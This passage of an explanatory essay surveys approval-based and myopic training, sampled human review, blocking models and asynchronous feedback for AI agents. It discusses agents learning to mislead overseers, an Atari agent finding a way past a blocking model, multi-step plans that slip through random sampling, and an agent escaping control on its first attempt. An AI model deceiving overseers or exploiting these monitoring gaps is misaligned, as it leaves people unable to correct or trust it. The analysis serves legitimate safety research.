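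Shah's most important reply depended on his assumption that the overseer is stronger than the agent. In debate, for example, the judge and one AI system can together oversee the other system. The agent then never has to outperform its overseer, though it may far outperform an unaided person. It can still propose an idea its overseer hadn't thought of, as long as the overseer could have reached it.

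This gives Ngo the intelligent overseer that his first argument requires. It helps less with the novel, because an overseer who can predict more of the agent's writing also encounters more of its propaganda. The added intelligence must therefore also make the overseer harder to persuade. Ngo said he had been assuming a stronger overseer, and that the answer would depend on how people and AI systems work together in practice. Shah conceded that an overseer weaker than the agent would probably have to judge by consequences.

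Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, found an exception to Ngo's argument. If training scores an agent only by how closely it matches the answer its overseer would have given, the overseer never has to evaluate the agent's plans, so the plans can't affect the score. Ngo thought this reasonable but didn't expect imitation to perform as well as other methods. He ended up preferring a mostly outcome-based process with some myopic supervision added.

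### Karnofsky's version and its price

Byrnes argued in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023, retitled in 2025 to include MONA) that this training gives up much more. The essay examines a version of the idea from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (2022) suggested asking an AI system for a plan and rewarding it for how good the plan looks to people instead of how well it works. To cheat, the system would have to mislead the person reading the plan instead of manipulating events in the world.

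In Byrnes's description of this training, the agent thinks in isolation, for hours if necessary, perhaps with a stored copy of the internet but no way to contact anyone. It then proposes a step, such as sending a particular email. Usually a simple program carries out the step at once. In a small share of cases, the developers stop the agent and audit the proposal without carrying it out. The audit's score changes only the behaviour that led from the previous step to this proposal.

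Byrnes agrees that this training solves one problem. Without it, an agent might do a little better at its task by quietly acquiring some money or influence. Its training would reinforce this, making the agent bolder and better at hiding it. In Karnofsky's version, all the behaviour that training reinforces takes place in isolation. The agent still learns to make its proposals look better than they are, and its explanations may become disinformation where the overseer can't check them. Byrnes considers this much less dangerous than an agent that learns to manipulate people into helping it escape.

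Byrnes objects mainly to the "alignment tax", the capability that developers give up for safety. For AI systems powerful enough to transform society, he thinks this tax might be infinite, meaning that an agent trained this way couldn't do anything significant.

Companies accept a similar loss when managers insist on understanding what their employees do, but Byrnes rejects the comparison. Even a lazy or selfish employee knows that someone may answer an email and that there will be a meeting about it next week. The agent optimises only for how its next proposal would look in an audit. Byrnes compares it to an employee who believes, while writing each email, that the world will end just before it is sent, and that their boss will then judge the draft and send them to heaven or hell.

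### One email out of a million

Suppose an agent designing an aeroplane proposes emailing a bolt supplier to ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This may be an excellent question, but the overseer hasn't worked on the design and doesn't know why the answer matters. The agent has that information, but getting the aeroplane built isn't one of its goals.

Byrnes therefore argues that the overseer's audit must be able to pick out the email, from a thousand or a million similar proposals, as the only one that advances the project. Just confirming that the email is reasonable would give the agent no reason to choose it over the rest. He expects the project to go worse than if the overseer did it alone, unless each audit repeats a large part of the work so far.

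More audits would help if the overseer can tell the emails apart even slightly. Suppose the useful email scores 0.61 on average and a useless one 0.60, with individual scores typically varying by 0.1. It would take about 800 audits of each to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. That is a lot of audits, but it is possible if many projects raise similar questions. But if the overseer gives both emails the same score on average, no number of audits will help.

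The agent's behaviour then depends on its existing habits, as Lindner said of ties. Byrnes imagines an agent that learns mainly by reinforcement, roughly as a human brain does, and he warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. A language model has been trained on a great deal of engineers' writing. Even if its overseer can't tell two emails apart, it may well choose the one a good engineer would send, because it learned to do so before approval-based training began. Byrnes's objection becomes more serious as agents get more of their ability from reinforcement and less from human writing.

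An AI assistant that had read the project's whole history could also supply much of the context the overseer lacks. Shah was counting on this kind of help, but the overseer would then have to trust the assistant.

### Useful questions and inexplicable moves

Byrnes expects particular trouble with actions that gather information. In his example, an agent is trying to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors some cars use to measure distance. It says it isn't sure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses, and proposes buying the official safety standard for $225.

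The value of waiting for feedback depends on what the agent doesn't know, which the overseer can't see. The agent may already be almost certain of the answer and claim to be unsure because auditors respond well to it. The overseer can consider whether they would be unsure themselves, but the agent has learned things from the project that they don't know and lacks some of their experience. Byrnes concludes that without tools to read the agent's internal state, developers can only train it to ask questions that seem useful to the overseer, which may not be the ones it needs answered.

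The mistake hardly matters at $225, and an overseer could approve of cheap checks as a general policy. It matters more in research, where an experiment might take weeks and be worthwhile only because it settles one particular doubt. Outcome-based training doesn't require anyone to understand the doubt, because agents that ask the right questions succeed more often, so training reinforces asking them.

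Byrnes also expects approval to rule out good actions whose reasons people can't follow. Like Farquhar and colleagues, he gives the example of AlphaGo's move 37. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in ten thousand. Byrnes quotes expert commentators on AlphaGo's style, who said that if they made such moves, "our teachers would slap our wrists". He thinks slow and thorough audits with AI assistance would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

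Lindner counted the same property as an advantage on Filan's podcast AXRP (2025), because it also rules out hacks that the overseer doesn't understand. An overseer who can't explain a move may not know whether it is brilliant or a hack, so ruling out such hacks also means losing brilliant moves.

AlphaGo Zero (2017), a later version of AlphaGo, suggests how an agent might learn such moves from judgement alone. It had a neural network that could propose moves quickly, and a slower search that used the network to explore possible continuations. Training the network to imitate the search's choices produced superhuman play. This method resembles Shah's proposal, with the search as an overseer that is stronger than the agent because it has more time. But the search also relied on estimates of who was winning, which the network had learned from the results of finished games. An overseer whose judgement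 had never been tested against results might not have done nearly as well.

### Goals that reach past the next audit

Even if developers accept the loss of capability, Byrnes thinks the agent may form long-term goals. To predict its score, the agent has to predict what the overseer expects to happen, which is usually related to what does happen. An agent that cares about those later events may therefore do well in audits. Training will weaken a goal that leads the agent to sacrifice its next score, but it will strengthen one that usually improves that score.

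The goal might cause trouble only in an unfamiliar situation, such as the agent's first real chance to escape its developers' control. A capable enough agent could escape on its first attempt, before a low score could correct its behaviour.

*Non-myopia stories*, an essay on how AI systems might come to care about the distant future, develops an example from one of Ngo's arguments. In each episode, an agent adds a feature to a company's software, and a programmer scores the feature by guessing how many users it will attract. The agent learns to forecast user growth itself and to choose features accordingly. It now acts on forecasts that extend far beyond the episode, although training never rewarded it for actual growth. But it might equally have learned to predict the programmer's guess. The two approaches would lead to different choices only where the programmer was wrong about users and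 the agent knew it.

There is little experimental evidence that such goals form, and most of it comes from training with a second, slower layer of selection. In an example from *Non-myopia stories*, a hundred agents learn from daily rewards, and every fifty days the developers replace the worst fifty with copies of the best. This favours agents that invest in later days, even though the daily rewards do not. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, adding such a layer sometimes produced far-sighted behaviour, and a simple learner sometimes showed it without one. Developers select in a similar way, though more weakly, when they try several training set-ups and keep the one that produces the best agent. If they choose between approval-trained agents by how their projects turn out, they reintroduce some selection for results.

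Karnofsky, whom Byrnes quotes, thinks these goals are noticeably less likely to cause trouble if training never reinforces the pursuit of unintended outcomes, and he takes seriously the possibility that they never will. Byrnes would stop worrying about an agent that could think only briefly between audits, but he doubts it could do much useful work. He also admits that his objections may have good answers he hasn't found.

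### How large the loss has been

In 2023 Byrnes thought the alignment tax might be zero or even negative for the AI systems of the time, because they weren't yet good at working things out for themselves. A result from that year in OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* fits this view. A reward model trained on human verdicts on each step of a solution picked a correct solution from many attempts for about 78% of the test problems, compared with about 72% for one trained only on final answers. However, this took around 800,000 human verdicts, on steps that people could check without waiting to see what happened. The reward models also only chose between finished solutions and did not train the model that wrote them.

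Much of the progress since then has come from rewarding results that a computer can check. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its model R1-Zero largely on whether final answers to mathematics problems were correct and whether code passed its tests. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps, but found it hard to define a step, to judge whether an intermediate step was right, and to stop models from exploiting a learned judge. The second difficulty is much like the one Ngo had predicted.

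Automatic checks of final answers don't explain all of the progress, though. In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write proofs. Alexander Wei, one of the researchers, said that progress on such problems required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards. Later that year DeepSeek reached the same standard with DeepSeekMath-V2, which it trained using a second model that read and graded each proof. DeepSeek graded the proofs because a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning.

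Grading a proof by reading it is a lot like approval. It works well because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on what happens after it is written, so the grader doesn't have to predict anything. The value of the email to the bolt supplier, however, depends on the reply and on what the agent does with it. Success with proofs therefore suggests that a judge can train very capable systems, but it is little evidence about whether a judge could train agents whose steps bring benefits much later.

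None of these projects trained a matching system on approval alone, so they don't measure the loss that Ngo and Byrnes predicted. Heath's grid-game experiment is a more direct test, but it was too small to settle the question. In 2025 a reader asked Shah why, if MONA could produce capable computer-using agents, companies weren't already using it to build them. He declined to speculate about their reasons, but said he could suggest improvements to even the most competent of them. He expected that an agent trained with MONA could be useful, but took no position on how it would compare with one trained on outcomes.

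Approval-based training may give up very little on tasks whose results nobody can check in time, because outcome-based training has no good reward to use there. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) gives long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research as areas where developers may have no outcomes to train on. For example, developers cannot reward an agent today for how a thirty-year pension policy turns out. They could reward a substitute, such as next year's opinion polls, but a strong optimiser might learn to improve the poll results while making the pensions worse.

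But overseers in these areas also have fewer chances to learn from their mistakes. A Go teacher has seen thousands of games end, and an engineer finds out whether the bolts hold. Someone who approves thirty-year policies may see only one or two finish in their career.

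## The case that people need to be asked only rarely

Waiting for approval slows an agent only a little if few of its actions have to wait. In Christiano's plan for approval-directed agents, an overseer judges a small random share of the actions, and the agent carries out the rest immediately. Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of human judgements needed by training a model to imitate the overseer, or by designing agents that ask for help only in unfamiliar situations.

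### Christiano's lottery

Christiano describes the procedure in Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*. It uses two learning systems: A proposes actions, and B can challenge them. Each time the agent has to act, it goes through these steps:

1. A proposes an action. With 99% probability the agent takes it at once, and nobody scores it.
2. In the other 1% of cases, the proposal goes to B. If B doesn't object, the agent takes the action. B gets a payoff of 0 and A gets no score.
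3. If B challenges the proposal, the agent holds it and calls the overseer. The overseer can consult other approval-directed agents, which have to send every one of their own proposals to B.
4. The overseer gives A +1 for a good proposal or −1 for a bad one, and gives B +1 or −1 for whether the challenge was appropriate.
5. The agent drops the challenged proposal, whatever its score, and asks A for a new one.

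In the sales-report job, about one of the hundred steps would reach B. If B challenged one in twenty of those, the overseer would judge one step in every twenty jobs. At ten minutes per judgement, the overseer would spend an average of half a minute per job, compared with more than sixteen hours if they reviewed every step.

Only scored proposals count in training, so A learns to propose whatever would score best if the overseer reviewed it. A can't save its good behaviour for reviewed steps, because it makes each proposal before the lottery decides whether that proposal will be reviewed. In Christiano's scheme an unreviewed action brings A no reward, so rarer reviews only slow A's learning and don't make cheating more rewarding. They do make it more rewarding in Baum's analysis, because there the agent is also rewarded for completing its mission. Christiano's scheme would have the same problem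 if the developers also rewarded A for finishing the job.

If B expects the overseer to agree with a challenge with probability p, the challenge has an expected payoff of p − (1 − p), which is positive only if p is above one half. Suppose a proposed command has a 10% chance of wiping the payroll records. If the overseer rewards B only for challenging commands that really would have wiped them, B expects −0.8 from a challenge and does better to stay silent. Whenever B stays silent, A gets no score and can't learn that anything was wrong. The overseer therefore has to reward B for challenging serious risks, including those that probably wouldn't have caused any harm.

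Christiano thought developers could already write this program, but he expected it to fall short of the best methods in most areas, partly because A has to justify its actions to a person. A drone can learn to fly from its successes and crashes much more easily than it can learn to explain why a particular motor adjustment was right. Christiano also hoped overseers could make the review secure by running it, seeing how A misled them and fixing the weakness. He acknowledged that this works only for failures that people can tolerate a few times.

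### What a one per cent sample catches

Suppose, for simplicity, that the overseer personally reviews a random share q of the actions and recognises every fault. If the agent keeps making the same mistake, the overseer will find it after about 1/q occurrences on average. The chance that it is still undiscovered after n occurrences is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

At a review rate of 1%, the overseer takes 100 occurrences on average to find a repeated mistake. The chance of finding it is even within 69 occurrences and 95% within about 300. That may be good enough if the mistake is leaving temporary files lying around. But the agent can delete the company's only backup just once, and that action escapes review with probability 1 − q, where q is the review rate. To reduce this probability to 1%, the overseer would have to review 99% of all actions.

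The right review rate for a recurring mistake depends on how much harm it does. If a review costs c, the agent takes N actions and each occurrence costs h, the expected total cost is about

cqN + h/q,

which is lowest when

q = √(h / cN).

Suppose the agent takes a million actions and each review costs $10. If a mistake costs $1,000 each time, it is best to review 1% of actions, with about $100,000 spent on reviews and $100,000 lost to the mistake. If it costs $10 million each time, as much as reviewing every action, it is best to review them all.

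Sampling is also weak against harmful plans spread over several steps. If a plan takes ten steps, a 1% sample has less than a 10% chance of including any of them, and the overseer then sees that step without the other nine. So although rare review is good for correcting habits, it won't reliably prevent disasters unless something can pick out the dangerous actions for review.

### Training a model to stand in for the person

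A reward model makes each human judgement go further, because it can apply what it learned from one action to many similar ones. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip. The reward model learned to score each moment so that

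P(a person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of the two clips. If the totals are 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. The agent then trained on the model's scores.

People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of their feedback was enough for most of the tasks. The agent maximised its total score over time, so this wasn't approval-based training, but a similar model can predict approval for single actions.

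However, people couldn't give all their feedback at the start and leave. When the researchers tried this with Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. Harder judgements can also take far more labels. For example, OpenAI's reward model for mathematics was trained on about 800,000 human labels.

The model that Saunders and colleagues trained to replace their human overseer had a harder task. In Pong, it even blocked every catastrophe by an agent trained to seek out the forbidden zone. It also succeeded in Space Invaders, where the catastrophe was shooting one's own defensive barriers. Both catastrophes were easy to recognise, and a person or model could prevent them at the last moment.

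The third game, Road Runner, was harder. The player runs from a coyote, and the researchers counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe. But an agent can earn more points by dying there at the right moment, because it then replays part of an easy level. An early version of the blocking model prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames the agent found another way, moving along the top of the screen to the corner and waiting for the coyote. The model presumably failed to recognise this as dangerous because the position looked so different from its training examples. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

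The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the model. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight, but it never reached zero. This agent found the weakness through random exploration. A strong optimiser would search much more thoroughly, so a blocking model that is right almost all the time may not be enough.

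Even when people rarely need to step in, they may have to watch constantly. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most systems in which people correct robots during training still rely on a human operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. In the paper's system, a second AI agent does these tasks and learns alongside the robot, while human takeover remains as a safety backstop. Saunders and colleagues similarly suggested that, in games, the person could take a break while the agent was in familiar rooms and return when it approached a new one. They warned that whatever decides when to call the person must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

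### Agents that know when to ask

Several theorists have studied whether an agent can make this decision itself. In their work, the overseer, usually called a mentor or advisor, shows the agent what to do instead of scoring its proposals. The agent waits for the overseer's answer before acting, so the answer is a form of blocking feedback.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of why the agent needs help. One action earns a point every round, and another leads to a trap where the agent earns nothing forever. The agent doesn't know which is which, and it can't safely try them to find out, because the first mistake is permanent.

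Kosoy's agent keeps a list of possible worlds, each with a guess about how the advisor would behave in it. It takes an action only if the advisor might take that action in every world still on the list. Otherwise it lets the advisor act and learns from what happens. Kosoy proves that the number of these delegations grows with about the fourth root of how far ahead the agent plans, so planning 10,000 times as far ahead takes only about ten times as many delegations. The proof assumes a finite number of worlds, situations and actions, and an advisor who never enters a trap and has some chance of taking the best action.

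*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows for much more complicated worlds. The agent considers just enough of the most probable worlds to cover a fixed share β of its belief, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those worlds. It hands control to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better, or when every plan might earn nothing.

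If β is high enough, this agent will probably never be the first to cause a given disaster, even if nobody has described the disaster to it. For any disaster, there is a possible world that matches the real one until the disaster happens and then pays nothing forever. Nothing the agent sees beforehand can distinguish the two worlds, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps taking the bad one into account. The chance of failure is at most

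(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the real world, and c is the probability of the disaster world relative to it. If w is one in a thousand and c is one in ten, β has to be 0.999999 to keep the chance of failure below 1%.

In the long run, Cohen and Hutter's agent does at least as well as its mentor, and its probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor chooses between two safe actions by flipping a coin, the agent learns to favour the one that gives more reward. But no computer could run this agent in a realistic environment, and the proof puts no limit on how many questions it asks. The results also assume that the real world is among the worlds the agent considers.

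### A theorem and its price

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) first prove that asking rarely can't work in general. In the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor would never cause one. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one region reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most of them.

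The outlook is better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that predicts what its mentor would do, then looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor showed it that action. If it finds none, it asks, and does what the mentor does. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.

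Their main theorem concerns an agent that runs for T steps without ever starting again, in situations described by n numbers. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, both the number of questions and the reward the agent loses compared with its mentor grow no faster than

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The theorem relies on four main assumptions:

- The mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn.
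- If the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, the probabilities of what happens next change by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalisation*.
- The agent can measure those distances exactly.
- The agent can see everything relevant about its current situation.

The exponent is always below 1, so the share of steps on which the agent asks eventually falls to zero. The following figures, which leave out the other factors, show that this can take a very long time.

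| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Limit on questions in the first million steps | Steps until the limit falls to 1 question per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 100 million |
| 10 | 530,000 | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 930,000 | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

These are upper limits, so a real agent might ask far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues expect that data collected in advance could reduce the number considerably, because their agent starts with no knowledge and learns only by asking. But they acknowledge the limit is "only barely sublinear" when n is large. A language-model agent's situation would take far more than a hundred numbers to describe, so the theorem gives little reason to think such an agent could ask rarely.

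### Where a strong optimiser breaks the assumptions

Plaut and colleagues compare measuring distances exactly to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. An imperfect detector is more dangerous with a strong optimiser, because the optimiser's search can lead to situations that people never anticipated, and the detector will misclassify some of them as familiar. In Road Runner, even an ordinary game-playing agent found a position that the blocking model misjudged.

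Local generalisation can also fail. A command that deletes a test database may differ by one word from a command that deletes the real one. Plaut and colleagues would reply that a good description of the situation puts these two commands far apart. They argue that the agent needs only a way to measure the distance between situations, not the description itself. But that measure still has to separate every pair of situations where the difference matters, including pairs that no designer thought of, and a strong optimiser is likely to find some of those.

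The theorem also needs an assumption that makes the mentor's rule learnable. One version covers a wide range of rules but requires that no small set of situations comes up too often. An agent that steers towards a few precisely chosen situations could violate this condition. The other version allows any sequence of situations but excludes even some very simple rules, such as acting whenever a measurement exceeds a threshold, if that threshold could be any number.

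The theorem also compares the agent only with its mentor. Christiano's test for scalability compares it with the best rival method, which might be much more capable than any available mentor. An agent trained using Plaut and colleagues' result could become about as good as an expert engineer without constant supervision. That would be very useful, but the result doesn't show that the agent could safely find designs the engineer would never have proposed.

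*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent could tell when to ask for help. The agent played CoinRun, a game in which it runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. The researchers then moved the coin to random places and let the agent ask for help from a second agent trained on the new levels.

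Asking for help always improved the results, but when the agent asked because it was uncertain about its next action, it mostly asked too late, at the far wall, after it had run past the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, and about as well as using software that looked for unusual images or unusual patterns inside the agent's network.

Trinh and colleagues trained a separate system on the new levels to decide when to ask, and it did far better than asking at random. It asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. They concluded that the original agent's network probably didn't represent the coin. The agent had never needed to notice the coin, so nothing inside the network could signal that it had moved.

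The experiment used a small agent in a simple game. A language model represents much more of what it reads, and may be better at recognising an unfamiliar situation. But the experiment still supports keeping some random review, because random review doesn't depend on the agent noticing that a situation is unfamiliar.

### What constant requests do to attention

Asking less often might also make people pay more attention to each question. When Anthropic launched auto mode, which lets Claude Code run most commands without asking, users were approving 93% of requests, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. By August 2026 they were approving 97%.

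A test described by the blog Hyrax gives stronger evidence of inattention than approval rates can. Testers faced 1,053 dangerous commands and stopped 143, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline during the session.

Fatigue may explain the fall in detection from 17% to 5%, but the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even when fresh, so fewer interruptions would not have fixed that. The earlier arithmetic also assumed that the overseer recognises every fault. With a 1% sample and an overseer who recognises 17% of faults, the agent would repeat a mistake about 590 times on average before the overseer stopped it, instead of 100.

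Too many requests can also lead people to remove the protection. Anthropic reports that some developers turned off Claude Code's permission checks completely. Its auto mode replaced most of the requests with automatic checks, and the company says team and enterprise customers who adopted it complete about 25% more code changes. Some of that difference may come from which customers chose to adopt it.

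People seem to look more closely at larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those users may have wanted a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan. It does suggest that an overseer with limited attention should review a few whole plans instead of hundreds of separate commands, as long as someone or something else checks that the commands follow the plan.

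## The case for learning while feedback is still on its way

Asking people less often saves their time, but the agent still has to stop and wait for each answer. Supporters of asynchronous feedback would let the agent keep working and training while people answer when they can.

When training doesn't wait for feedback, an overseer can spend ten minutes or a whole weekend evaluating one step. But the score may then apply to an older version of the agent, and the main technical problem is how to use it to train the new version.

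### From an action to a late update

In the sales-report job, an asynchronous system could handle step 12 like this:

1. The agent rewrites the sorting function at once.
2. The system logs what the agent had seen, what it did, which version of the policy chose the action, and how probable that version made it.
3. The system adds a question about step 12 to the reviewers' queue.
4. The agent goes on to step 13, and training goes on with scores for earlier work.
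5. Two hours later, a reviewer opens the question and gives the step 0.8.
6. The system finds the log entry for step 12 and attaches the score to it.
7. Training updates the current policy, after correcting for how much the policy has changed since step 12.

The correction in the last step multiplies the update by

(probability of the action under the current policy) / (probability under the policy that took it).

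Suppose the old version chose the new sorting with probability 0.4 and the current version would choose it with probability 0.1. The score then counts for a quarter as much, because the current version would take this step a quarter as often. The agent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* saved the old probabilities so that it could apply this correction while learning repeatedly from stored experience.

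With language models, the correction can easily become very large. A step may contain hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the correction multiplies the ratios for all of them. If the current version makes each of 500 tokens just 1% more probable, the whole step becomes about 145 times more probable, and its score could outweigh all the others.

The score can train a reward model instead of the policy, as in the 2017 experiments with Atari games and simulated robots, where people compared clips while the agent continued to train. A late score then does less damage, because "this action deserved 0.8 in this situation" is still a valid example for the reward model even if the policy has since changed. But if the policy changes quickly, the reward model has to score behaviour that nobody has judged yet.

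### Matching the score to the action

Matching feedback to the right action is easy when each question has a label, as in the list above, but harder when a person watches an agent live and presses a key, because the key press doesn't identify the action it is about. COACH and its successor assume a fixed delay, which was one step, or just over a second, in the successor's Minecraft tasks. Both also spread each score over earlier actions, with less weight on more distant ones, so that a person can praise or criticise a whole sequence.

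Real delays vary with a person's attention and the difficulty of the judgement, so *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) simulated an observer with an unpredictable delay. The agent navigated a small maze, and the observer gave +1 when it moved closer to the goal and −1 when it didn't. The score arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60%, and two steps late 10%. An agent that treats every score as immediate attaches 70% of them to the wrong step.

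The researchers write that ignoring the delay can make human feedback harmful to existing algorithms, but their maze results are milder. When the feedback scores arrived promptly, an agent that added them to the maze's own rewards learned better than one that used the maze's rewards alone. When the scores were delayed, it lost this advantage but did no worse than the other agent.

Their own agent applied each score to all the recent steps it might refer to, treating delays of zero, one and two steps as equally likely. This assumption was deliberately wrong, but the agent still outperformed the others in the maze and in a taxi-driving game. It kept its predictions of human approval separate from its estimates of the game's reward, and relied on approval less and less over time. The finished agent therefore followed the game's reward, and approval only helped it explore. A rough guess about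 timing may be enough when the error is a step or two, but feedback delayed by two hours needs labels.

### Robots that practise while people answer remotely

In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) built a system called GEAR and tested it by leaving two real robots to practise while people recruited online answered questions about them. A TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, had to drive between opposite corners of a furnished room. A robot arm had to push a bowl between two corners of an arena.

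Each question asked which of two situations was closer to the goal. A model trained on the answers estimated how close any situation was. The robot then chose a promising situation that it could probably reach, went there and explored. It learned how to get to places from its own recordings, by treating each place it had reached as its intended destination.

| | TurtleBot | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
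| Demonstrations at the start | About 10 | About 10 |
| Length of practice | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| Answers from people | 453 | 200 |
| People who answered | 40 | 22 |
| Result | Learned the task | Learned the task |

The annotators took about two minutes to answer twelve questions. At that rate, the TurtleBot needed about 75 minutes of human attention during eight hours of practice. The robots also needed someone to nudge the bowl out of a corner about once every half hour.

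In simulation, Balsells and colleagues also varied how often people gave feedback. With less frequent feedback, the robot needed fewer answers in total but took longer to learn. In a simulated navigation task, a crowd of non-experts trained the robot about as well as experts did.

GEAR is good evidence that people don't have to be on call, but its questions were unusually well suited to late answers. If the sofa is closer to the far corner than the table is, it will still be closer tomorrow, however much the robot has learned. The annotators also never judged the robot's actions, so a wrong or late answer could send it to explore an unhelpful part of the room but couldn't directly teach it a bad movement.

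### Longer jobs and everyday use

Language-model agents can also work for many hours without someone watching every step. In *Interaction as Intelligence Part II*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had people supervise agents doing AI research tasks, some for more than 30 hours. A person checked in occasionally and wrote advice when the agent seemed to be going wrong. The system stored the advice and delivered it after the agent's next action, so the agent never paused for it.

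The researchers then trained a model on recordings of this work, leaving out the faulty steps. It scored over 50% higher than the untrained model on a test of research tasks, and 28% higher than a version trained on work done without human advice. This wasn't approval-based training, because people gave instructions instead of scores, but the result suggests that occasional human attention can improve the training data for jobs too long for anyone to follow step by step.

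*OpenClaw-RL*, a system from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), treats a user's next message as feedback on the agent's previous response, so people don't need to answer review questions. A second model reads both and votes several times on whether the response was good, bad or neutral, and the majority vote becomes the score. If the user complains, for example that the agent should have checked a file first, the second model can also turn the complaint into a hint about what to do differently. Separate components serve users, judge responses and train the policy without waiting for one another.

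Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated users with different professions, and the agent adapted to each user's preferences within about ten sessions. But the judge scores a response after seeing what it led to, which may bring back some of the incentives that approval-based training was supposed to remove.

### What asynchronous RLHF removed

The usual way to train a chatbot on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes a batch of answers, a reward model scores them, and training updates the model before it writes the next batch. The chips used for training may sit idle while the model writes answers, and the chips used for writing answers may sit idle during the update.

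In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) used some chips to generate new answers while others trained the model on the previous batch, so training always used answers from a slightly older version of the model. With an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, training took 38% less time than with the usual method. Under both methods, a judge model rated the trained model's answers above human-written ones 57.2% of the time, up from 31.8% before this training. On school mathematics problems, the asynchronous method cut training from 218 minutes to 129 and reached 52.6% accuracy, compared with 52.2% for the usual method.

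No person scored answers during these runs. The chatbot's reward model was trained on judgements from another AI model, GPT-4o, and a program checked the final answers in mathematics. The method therefore removed a wait between groups of chips rather than a wait for human feedback.

Noukhovitch and colleagues note that rewards may sometimes need human labels and arrive more slowly than training can use them. To use the spare time, they tried updating the model two or three times on the same batch. The smaller models learned more from each answer but moved further from their original behaviour for the same gain in quality. In approval-based training, repeated updates would mean relying more heavily on a few old human judgments, including any mistaken ones.

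### How performance falls with staleness

*Staleness* is the gap between the version of the agent that produced an action and the version being updated when the action's score arrives. Researchers usually measure it in updates. To test its effect, Noukhovitch and colleagues had a model write between 1 and 64 small batches of answers at once, then trained it on them one after another. By the last of 64 batches, the model had gone through 63 updates since writing the answers.

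Performance generally fell as staleness rose, though one batch and two gave similar results. PPO, a standard algorithm, did best with fresh answers but deteriorated badly with old ones. Online DPO, which trains the model to prefer the better of two answers it has written, was the only method to learn reasonably well with 64 batches. Larger models were also less affected by staleness. A model with 410 million parameters lost much of its performance at 16 or 32 batches, while one with 2.8 billion stayed close to its best even at 64. A larger reward model didn't help in the same way.

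Asynchronous training has since become common for large models, and researchers in 2026 are still trying to make it stable. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports that allowing older data slows early learning. *GAC* (2026) reports that training with GRPO, a common algorithm, collapses when the data is 32 updates old, but remains stable with the paper's correction. With data 16 updates old, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the correction scored 53.7% on reasoning tests, compared with 53.8% for training on fresh data. Rival corrections scored 4 to 5 points lower.

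Another approach is to give older data less influence. Training algorithms often limit how far one update can change the policy. *Stale but Stable* (2026) proposes a tighter limit for older data, because applying a limit strict enough for the oldest data to all of it would slow learning from the rest.

*COPC* (2026) points out that adjusting the weight of an old action isn't enough, because the action's usefulness also depends on what the agent does next. If an old version of the agent often rewrote the sorting function without testing it, its records would make the rewrite look like a poor choice, even though the current version always runs the tests. *COPC* corrects both the action's weight and the estimate of its usefulness. Its gains persisted with data 64 updates old, and it trained 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO.

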